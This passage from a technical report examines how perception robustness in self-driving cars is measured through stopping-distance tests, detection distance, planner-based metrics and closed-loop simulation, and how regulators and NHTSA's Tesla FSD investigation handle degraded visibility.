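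Missed objects and false detections both count as errors. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.806 on both coverage and certainty. With five models, coverage rose to 0.956 and certainty fell to 0.628, so for roughly a third of the objects, some models were right and others were wrong. This disagreement shows that a good voting rule could help, but not that the model in a particular car is wrong.

The voting rule determines how much of that potential a vehicle gets. With all five models, mAP was 0.563 if the system kept every detection, 0.559 if it required a majority and 0.410 if it required all five to agree. RetinaNet, the best of the five, scored 0.588 alone, so a car using all five could detect objects less accurately than one using only RetinaNet.

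Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are alike. Nagao and Machida found that two versions of YOLO together covered 85.5% of objects, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, covered 92.9%. Vassilev and colleagues' ensemble contains two versions of YOLO and three DETR-type detectors, and models of the same type are likely to miss the same signs. Testers should therefore apply the stopping-distance test to each model separately or, if a vehicle carries several, to the output its voting rule sends to the planner.

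The five models were also trained on general photographs instead of road footage. They recognise stop signs well in clear weather, but their training included far fewer signs in fog, in darkness or in CARLA's graphics. This could have a large effect, since Panwar and colleagues more than doubled a detector's mAP in dense simulated fog by training it on the same fog. A production system would therefore probably fail less often in the simulator than the published results suggest, and those results cannot show how it would perform on the road. A manufacturer would have to repeat the test with its own model and, for at least some conditions, with real images.

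### Rain on a dry road

All simulated scenes use the dry stopping distance of 25.55 metres, even though 648 of the 972 scenarios in the first set include rain, which makes the test too lenient. If the mean reaches 0.75 at 30 metres in heavy rain and stays there, the system passes. But with the study's wet friction and a reaction time of one second, the car would pass the sign at 22 miles per hour. With the highway agency's deceleration of 0.4 g instead, it would pass the sign at 16 miles per hour.

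CARLA does not correct for this automatically, because its weather changes only what the cameras record, not the physics of driving (*World and client*, CARLA documentation). The tester has to calculate a separate distance for each scene from its speed and road surface. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) recalculates a safety distance at every time step and counts any object missed within it as safety-critical. Recordings of the wet scenes would also have to start farther away, because the farthest reading that Vassilev and colleagues quote from the simulation, at 43.55 metres, is already inside the wet stopping distance. Hawkins's requirement for stop signs, which starts at 80 metres, would leave a margin of 29 metres.

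Driving more slowly also shortens the stopping distance. At 20 miles per hour on the wet road, a car needs about the same 25.55 metres to stop as it does at 30 on the dry road. Testers could therefore report the highest speed at which the system would have recognised the sign in time, which is more useful to a developer than a result of "fail". For the half-hidden sign in clear weather, that speed is about 19 miles per hour.

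A single line at 25.55 metres also treats a sign recognised at 25 metres as a complete failure and one recognised at 26 as a complete success. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a braking controller that calculates how hard the car must brake for an object at a given range. Without its safety margin, its term for relative speed and its upper limit of 9 m/s², the formula is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

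With a speed of 30 miles per hour and a reaction time of one second, it gives these values:

| Sign recognised at | Braking needed | Comparison with the highway agency's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.25 g | possible on a wet road, but not quite on snow |
| 40 m | 0.34 g | about what road designers assume |
| 30 m | 0.55 g | hard braking on a dry road; may be impossible on a wet one |
| 25.55 m | 0.76 g | emergency stop on a dry road |
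| 20 m | 1.39 g | impossible for an ordinary car |

This scale separates a comfortable stop from a barely possible one, and a tester can compare the same result with any road surface. (How the planner then uses such a detection is a separate matter.)

### A reliable distance for each detector

A better score than the mean of five models is the farthest distance at which one model recognises the object reliably. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, define it as

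$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y_x > y_0) > p_0\}$$

Here $y_x$ is the detection's IoU multiplied by its confidence at distance $x$, $y_0$ is the required quality, and $p_0$ is the required probability of reaching it. The perception characteristics distance (PCD) is calculated by fitting a smooth curve to the results over distance and estimating how widely individual frames scatter around it. PCD therefore accounts for variation between frames, such as when a detector averages 0.6 at 40 metres but ranges from 0.2 to 1.

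They suggest low values for both thresholds, about 0.1 to 0.3, when a vehicle must brake for pedestrians. A low $y_0$ makes sense because a badly placed box is still a reason to brake, but a low $p_0$ is unjustified because it lengthens the published distance without increasing the detector's actual range. With a $p_0$ of 0.2, the detector could miss the pedestrian in nearly 80% of frames at the stated distance.

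In the tests, a car drove along a track in Virginia towards a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, both one lane to the side. Towers beside the track produced the rain. The paper gives the rate as 64 mm/h in the main text but as 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement. The table shows the distances in metres, averaged over all values of both thresholds.

| Detector | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Pedestrian, clear day | Pedestrian, rainy day | Pedestrian, rainy night |
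|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 22 | 13 | 14 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 10 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 35 | 24 |

In daytime rain, four of the five detectors recognised the car from beyond NIST's wet stopping distance of 50.72 metres, but on a rainy night none did. No detector recognised the pedestrian from that far in any condition, and even on a clear day only GLIP recognised the pedestrian from more than 25.55 metres away.

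These distances don't show whether a car could stop in time. They are averaged over thresholds ranging from very strict, which shorten the distance, to very loose, which lengthen it. The models also had no extra training for this track. GLIP recognised the pedestrian from farther away in daytime rain than in clear weather, so the figures are probably imprecise. To support a safety claim, a developer would fix both thresholds in advance and measure the distance over many approaches to the object.

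The rankings by distance and by average precision usually agreed. On the rainy night, however, DyHead had a slightly higher average precision for the car than GLIP, 0.144 against 0.133, but GLIP's reliable distance was 16 metres longer. At 30 miles per hour, that gives the self-driving car another 1.2 seconds to react and brake.

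## Do detection scores predict safe driving?

Detection scores predict fairly well which of several detectors will make a simulated car drive better, but they are poor at predicting which input disturbances will make a particular car crash. One reason is that the scores give every missed object the same weight.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and its detector misses a parked car 5 metres behind it and a pedestrian standing in its path 20 metres ahead. The first miss is harmless and the second could kill someone, but both lower mAP by about the same amount if the test set contains equally many cars and pedestrians, because each miss then lowers recall for its class by the same amount.

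### Weighting a miss by its consequences

Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, is a better basis for weighting objects than distance alone. It is 1.5 seconds for the pedestrian, while the parked car has none because the gap is growing. The simplest correction, which weights each object by one divided by its distance, ranks the two in the wrong order, giving the parked car a weight of 0.20 and the pedestrian 0.05.

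Time to collision doesn't distinguish a missed object from a false detection, although the first calls for late, hard braking and the second causes needless braking. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score the two separately. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake if it noticed the object now. If the object is standing still ahead, their equations reduce to the braking formula used with the stopping distance. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the braking needed for the pedestrian is

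$$a = \frac{13.4^2}{2(20 - 13.4 \times 0.3)} \approx 5.6 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The parked car scores zero because it is behind. The score for the whole miss, called the maximum deceleration rate, is the highest value of $a$ while the miss lasts. Kaul and colleagues call values below 2 safe, 4 to 6 critical and above 6 imminent. If the detector still missed the pedestrian at 13 metres, the score would reach 10, their upper limit.

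A false detection can be measured by how much it would slow the car, which is the average braking it would cause multiplied by the time it lasts. In one example, a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead persisted for 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second (26 km/h). On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint reported more false cars than the older AB3DMOT system (40,172 against 36,239), but they would have caused a smaller total loss of speed (39,955 m/s against 60,242 m/s) because AB3DMOT's lasted longer. The order was reversed on a second dataset. BEVFusion had by far the lowest total on nuScenes, at 4,723 m/s, but it missed more cars than either of the others, and its misses required the most braking.

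The formula uses only distance along the autonomous car's heading, so it needs a filter to remove objects that the car could not hit. Kaul and colleagues' filter estimates the region each vehicle could reach within five seconds and keeps an object if its region overlaps the autonomous car's. After five seconds, each region extends about 26 metres to either side, so the filter keeps 98% of missed objects. Roughly 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical or worse on nuScenes were not in the autonomous car's path. A stricter filter, which moves each vehicle along a single predicted path, keeps only 2% of missed objects but may drop some that a later manoeuvre would make dangerous. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures worth examining, but advise against using them for safety certification.

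Whether an object is dangerous also depends on where the lane is. *EPSM* (2025) therefore combines object and lane detection in one safety score from 0 to 1.

### Comparing plans instead of boxes

Another approach is to let a planner decide which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. For each moment, the network assigns a probability to every 30-centimetre square of a grid. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

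$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\bigr)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position at a time $\Delta$ from now. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of $p \ln(p/q)$ over all squares, where $p$ is a square's probability given the true objects and $q$ is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector has a planning KL-divergence (PKL) of 0, and higher values are worse.

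To apply this to the two misses, reduce the grid to two outcomes at a single moment: the car brakes or it keeps going. Suppose the planner gives braking a probability of 95% if it knows about the pedestrian and 5% if it doesn't. Missing the pedestrian then contributes

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65$$

Missing the parked car leaves both probabilities unchanged and contributes 0.

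When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse if those vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes detection score (NDS) hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections that the two scores ranked in opposite orders and asked which was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. Some comments suggest that participants mistook detection errors for actual collisions, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

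PKL also inherits the planner's weaknesses. The square the planner rated most likely was the right one only 19% of the time. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that the planner doesn't know the car's route, so it may not know whether to turn left or right at a junction. In the same paper's results, PKL also depends strongly on speed. One detector had an mAP of 0.49 both when the car was stationary and when it was moving slowly, but its PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.24 when it was moving. A stationary car will usually stay where it is whatever the detector misses, but a detector that misses a pedestrian at a red light may still miss them when the light turns green.

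### Sixteen detectors in simulated traffic

Researchers can find out which scores predict driving by putting different detectors in the same car and counting its crashes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) did this in the CARLA simulator with 16 lidar detectors and one planner, PlanT. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The test was closed-loop, meaning the car carried out its plans and had to deal with the results. The table gives the size of the correlation between each offline score and two outcomes. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

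| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Average distance between the two planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the ends of the two paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96, the highest in the study. This weighting fails on the parked car and the pedestrian, but it works well on average, probably because most collisions in dense traffic involve something close by.

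Schreier and colleagues tested too few detectors to establish their conclusion that NDS is the most predictive score. With 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.62 to 0.95. The 16 were eight designs at two stages of training, so they were not fully independent. The paper also warns against relying only on scores based on a planner, but the study compared paths planned by PlanT and did not test PKL itself.

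Still, a four-minute calculation that gives roughly the same ranking as three days of simulated driving is useful. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also checks its safety-oriented detection score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Neither check shows that a detector's loss of accuracy in fog predicts crashes in fog. To show that, testers have to keep the detector the same and change the input.

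### Disturbing the sensors of a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) first applied 72 camera and lidar corruptions to recorded data. Some ran fast enough to use on live sensor data, and the paper tested these on a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. In the lidar tests, software grouped laser points into obstacles and a separate planner steered around them.

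The offline score was the share of the original detections that survived the corruption. The rank correlation between lost detections and failed drives was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.61. Errors in box position correlated even more weakly with failure, at 0.19. Of the five corruption settings with the worst offline scores, only two were among the five worst for driving.

Randomly thinning the laser points removed 26% of detections on average, yet the car completed its route at the strongest setting. Impulse noise removed under 4%, but the car failed at all three noise levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles disappear from the detections and reappear a moment later, which may have prevented the planner from settling on a path.

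Several features of the study could have lowered the correlation. The researchers appear to have driven each setting only once, so chance affects every result. The offline score also ignores false detections, so it does not drop when noise produces a false obstacle. The detector used geometric rules, and a neural network might respond differently.

Other work supports the explanation that brief gaps in detection matter. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs when the vehicle ahead vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A 0.4-second gap is under 1% of the frames in a one-minute recording, so it would hardly affect average precision.

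Most detection errors do not affect the drive. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave a planner the objects that a low-compute detector and a higher-compute one would report in 1,440 recorded situations. The planner's safety loss changed in only 45 of them, and in only six when the test left out false detections.

A tester can also count the car's braking errors directly. *Check Your Blind Spots* does this on 155 simulated routes, running each three times. It counts episodes in which the car should have braked but didn't, and times it braked hard unnecessarily. All the systems it compares use the same detector and braking controller but examine different parts of the image. They made significantly different numbers of errors, which a single mAP for the detector would not show.

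### Robustness as the size of a set

A robustness criterion normally fixes a range of inputs and asks whether the score stays above the pass mark. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, reverse this. They fix the pass mark for the whole system and measure how large a range it can handle:

$$S = \{\epsilon : \mathbb{E}\left[C(f(p_\epsilon(x)))\right] < c\}$$

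Here $p_\epsilon(x)$ is the input shifted by an amount $\epsilon$, $f$ is the whole system, $C$ is the cost of what the system does, and $c$ is the highest acceptable average cost. The robustness score is the size of $S$ as a share of all the shifts considered. If a car's average cost stayed below the limit for haze settings from 0 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, its score would be 0.45.

One of their two examples is an aircraft system that looks for vehicles on a runway. They made its camera images brighter and darker and set the miss rate limit at 45%. The simplest tracker scored 0.93. A tracker that used the detector's confidence scored 0.82, although it missed slightly fewer objects in unaltered images.

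The driving example changes the last recorded movement of the nearest vehicle, which the system uses to forecast where that vehicle will go, and leaves the images unchanged. A planner that stays in its lane when the forecast is uncertain had a robustness score of 1.00 for overall driving quality but 0.00 for safety, measured by how close the car came to others. It exceeded the safety limit even without any disturbance. A robustness score of 1.00 therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure of driving it is based on.

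A score of zero can also be misleading. Another planner scored 0.00 for overall quality although its average without disturbances was well within the limit. The method counts a shift only if the tests show with 90% certainty that the system passes, so the set of counted shifts may be small partly because there were too few tests.

The average is a bigger concern for safety. If distances are in metres, the safety limit lets the car come an average of 2 centimetres closer to others than it would with a perfect forecast. A car that came 2 metres closer in one scene in a hundred, and no closer in the rest, would still be within the limit, even though that one scene might be a collision. The method also evaluates each plan separately, so it misses errors that build up as the car drives.

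Two cars could get the same score because they cope with equally large sets of conditions, even if the conditions themselves differ. One might cope with everything from normal to dazzling light and the other with everything from normal light to darkness, so only the second could drive at night. A developer should therefore publish the set of conditions itself and check that it contains the whole operational design domain.

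### What one planner can hide

All these system-level scores depend on the planner used. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a case where false objects near the car greatly changed the costs the planner assigned to its options but hardly changed the path it chose, and the error barely affected the PKL score. A planner with slightly different priorities might have braked hard for the same false objects. Schreier and colleagues likewise call their use of a single planner an important limitation.

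If a manufacturer sells a car with one known planner, detection errors which that planner tolerates do no harm, but they could after a software update changes the planner. Knowing which errors one planner tolerates also doesn't help anyone choose a detector for a different vehicle.

It is better to report both planner-based and planner-independent scores. Philion and colleagues do not want PKL to replace other measures, and *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) argues for keeping planner-independent scores as long as they predict driving best. If a system has poor recall for nearby pedestrians but a good planning score, the developer knows that its safety depends on this particular planner and can test the system with a second planner.

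### When one network does everything

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a planned path. Some of these networks don't output detections, so mAP can't be computed for them. Others, such as UniAD, do output detections but don't rely on them alone to plan. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), UniAD still responds internally to vehicles that its tracker has missed. Across the planners in that study, 71 to 85% of collisions involved an object that the network had detected, and only 11 to 21% involved an undetected one. Detection scores can still help developers diagnose such a network, but they measure only a minor cause of its crashes.

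Researchers often compare the network's planned path with the one a human driver took and check whether the planned path would hit anything. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) runs both checks on corrupted images. Two milder levels of darkness hardly affected its model, but the most severe level raised the average path error from 0.39 to 0.91 metres and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.46%.

Path error is a poor predictor of driving, however. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for networks tested both on recordings and in CARLA. For seven networks, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, which is not statistically significant. (The seven pairs of results they list give only −0.14.) For eight networks, the correlation with a newer score from the NAVSIM benchmark was 0.90:

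$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. A collision can reduce the score to zero even if the rest of the drive goes well.

Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. This is partly because CARLA calculates the score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each fault, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly. Under one of the two protocols that Wang and colleagues describe, slow-driving penalties accumulate, so a car that completes its route but is penalized three times for slowness scores 34, while one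 that completes it but hits a pedestrian scores 50. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the score can also fall as a car completes more of a long route. With a penalty of 0.6 for each vehicle it hits, a car that stops halfway after two collisions scores 18, and one that finishes with four scores 13. A safety test should therefore report collisions separately.

Lambertenghi and colleagues got similar results in a real car with an end-to-end network that steers from camera images. The rank correlation between the network's offline steering error and failed drives was 0.56, but none of the five worst settings offline was among the five worst on the road. They then retrained the network with artificially corrupted images and tested both versions in real glare, on a wet road, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen. The original network completed one of 12 drives and the retrained one all 12, although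 both had trained on the street where they were tested.

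## What do regulators require when conditions degrade the sensors?

Regulators mostly require a self-driving vehicle to recognise when conditions exceed its limits and to respond safely. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in Europe, Britain, China or the United States sets a minimum detection score for perception systems in fog, glare or dust. The manufacturer usually proposes the range of conditions and the evidence, and an authority decides whether they are good enough.

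### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a common framework for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States and China, and it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law.

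Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. ERTICO (2026), a European transport partnership, gave late July 2026 as the starting date, which conflicts with the official notice.

The framework contains few numbers. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft of the global version requires the vehicle to detect and respond to objects and events, and the manufacturer to describe the weather and light in which it can do so, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that both drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict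 test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

A good argument for this approach is that Regulation 185 covers everything from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries, and one fog test would hardly suit both a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. Manufacturers could also train their models on a published test, as some researchers do with corruption benchmarks. But without a common test, two authorities can accept different levels of performance in the same fog, and outsiders cannot compare the vehicles unless manufacturers publish their evidence.

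### An older rule with a distance in it

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets minimum detection distances for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision by the driver. A system with a top speed of 60 km/h must be able to detect road users at least 46 metres ahead, and an amendment for speeds up to 130 km/h requires longer distances.

Using the stopping-distance formula from the NIST study and a reaction time of one second, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 36 metres to stop on a dry road and about 52 metres on a wet road, where it brakes at 0.4 g. On a wet road, a system that only just meets the requirement would therefore detect a stationary car too late.

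Regulation 157 requires a detection range of 46 metres only in good conditions. If weather such as fog shortens the range, the system must detect this and compensate, for example by slowing down, handing control back to the driver or not switching on. The manufacturer devises this strategy and explains it to the approval authority.

### Europe, Britain and China

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, and the vehicle must detect when it no longer meets that domain's conditions. The 2022 text suggests an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but lets the manufacturer argue for a different measure. Demonstrating that rate on the road with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours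 without a death, which is too many to drive in fog alone.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers robustness, but it does not apply directly to cars. Type-approval law governs vehicles instead, though the Act requires the Commission to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules. Article 15 sets no pass threshold and requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness.

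Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorisation will specify the places and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, so the state will approve the range of inputs case by case. In 2025, the government planned to have the full regulatory system running in the second half of 2027.

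The British comparison could become a workable pass mark for bad weather, because human drivers already have a rule for it. The Highway Code tells them to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. If a perception system reliably detects obstacles up to 50 metres away in heavy rain, the vehicle could drive at up to about 36 miles per hour, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 0.4 g. Applying the rule would be difficult because the software must estimate its current detection range.

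In China, guidance that the industry ministry issued in 2021 likewise requires an automated vehicle to recognise whether it still meets its design operating conditions and, if not, to reduce the risk. The authorities set some of those conditions themselves when they approved the first two level 3 cars in December 2025, limiting them to particular roads in Chongqing and Beijing and to 50 and 80 km/h. In September 2025, the ministry also proposed a mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems, with tests on tracks and public roads.

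The table sorts these rules by the three parts of a robustness criterion.

| Rule | Range of weather and light | Score for perception | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Manufacturer describes it | Manufacturer chooses | No common figure; authority judges the safety case |
| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturer explains how the system copes with a reduced range | Detection distance ahead | 46 m at 60 km/h, without a figure for fog |
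| EU regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer defines it | Manufacturer chooses | None for perception; suggested death rate for the whole vehicle |
| British Act of 2024 | Set in each authorisation | None specified | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver |
| Chinese guidance of 2021 | Manufacturer defines it | None specified | No figure |

Of the score, the range and the pass mark, the law most often leaves the score entirely to the manufacturer. The range is more negotiable, since an authority can reject or restrict the domain a manufacturer proposes. Pass marks usually apply only to the whole vehicle and are stated in words, such as "unreasonable risk", which the manufacturer then has to translate into metres or missed objects.

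### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. One of the standards, a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, requires cars to avoid hitting a test pedestrian in daylight and in darkness, but its tests exclude rain, fog and smoke. For those conditions, NHTSA has to look for defects by investigating crashes, as it is doing with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

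FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras no longer show the road clearly and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. When it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, the number of crashes had grown to nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It began an engineering analysis, EA26002, the same day. The document opening that analysis, which has the same title, gives the number of vehicles as 3,203,754 and lists six more incidents for examination.

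In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In the crashes that came to light through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor therefore failed when it was most needed, because the detector had failed too.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the figures of nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A rate for low visibility would also require the distance FSD has driven in low visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

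### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) made 24 requests of Tesla, several of which are in effect requests for robustness test results. Tesla must give the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where severity varies, NHTSA wants it in physical terms such as visibility range or fog density, and most corruption benchmarks don't give severity in these terms. A maximum distance can come from a single lucky frame, so it would be more useful to report the distance at which FSD detects an object with a stated probability, as in Jiang and colleagues' measure.

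NHTSA also asks for the monitor's counts of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, its thresholds, and the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust. It asks how long the monitor takes to recognise that the view is obscured, measured from when the obscurity first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

The timing matters because a monitor can make few errors and still warn late. Suppose a car spends 100 seconds in each fog bank and the monitor always misses the first five. It flags 95% of the foggy frames, but at 65 miles per hour the car travels 145 metres before the monitor reacts.

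NHTSA says that drivers need "sufficient time to respond" but gives no number, though figures that road engineers use suggest one. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 73 metres before braking, and an emergency stop at 0.7 g takes another 61. To stop for a stationary car, the driver would need the warning about 134 metres away, or 4.6 seconds before reaching it at that speed. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a monitor has to react to the fog itself, because a warning triggered when the cameras lose a particular vehicle will come too late.

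The letter also has gaps. It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and says that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness, but night caused the largest loss of accuracy in Mahin and colleagues' tests of camera detectors. NHTSA also names airborne dust as a concern but omits it from the list of conditions for detection distances.

NHTSA has asked Tesla why it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. It also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and needless braking in low visibility, and whether those changes increased missed detections. Manufacturers have an incentive to make warnings rarer or less noticeable, because drivers are much more likely to notice a false alarm than a missing one.

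### Tesla's position

Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive whenever they use FSD. This makes the driver the backup when the cameras fail. Drivers can see fog themselves, but they cannot see what the software can no longer detect, and glare that blinds a camera may look manageable to them. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits.

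Tesla has also improved the monitor. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a further technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the vehicles that use the technique.

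Tesla's public statements go much further than its manuals. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, chief executive Elon Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla also wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA lists both statements in its letter and asks whether they match what FSD can do. Read literally, they describe an operational design domain with no weather limit, which Tesla would need very strong evidence to support.

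NHTSA wanted all the answers by 12 August 2026. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes and on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection distances, warning times and the monitor's errors were still due in August. By early December there was no public sign of a recall or of the case closing. An engineering analysis is the last stage before either outcome, according to Electrek (2026).
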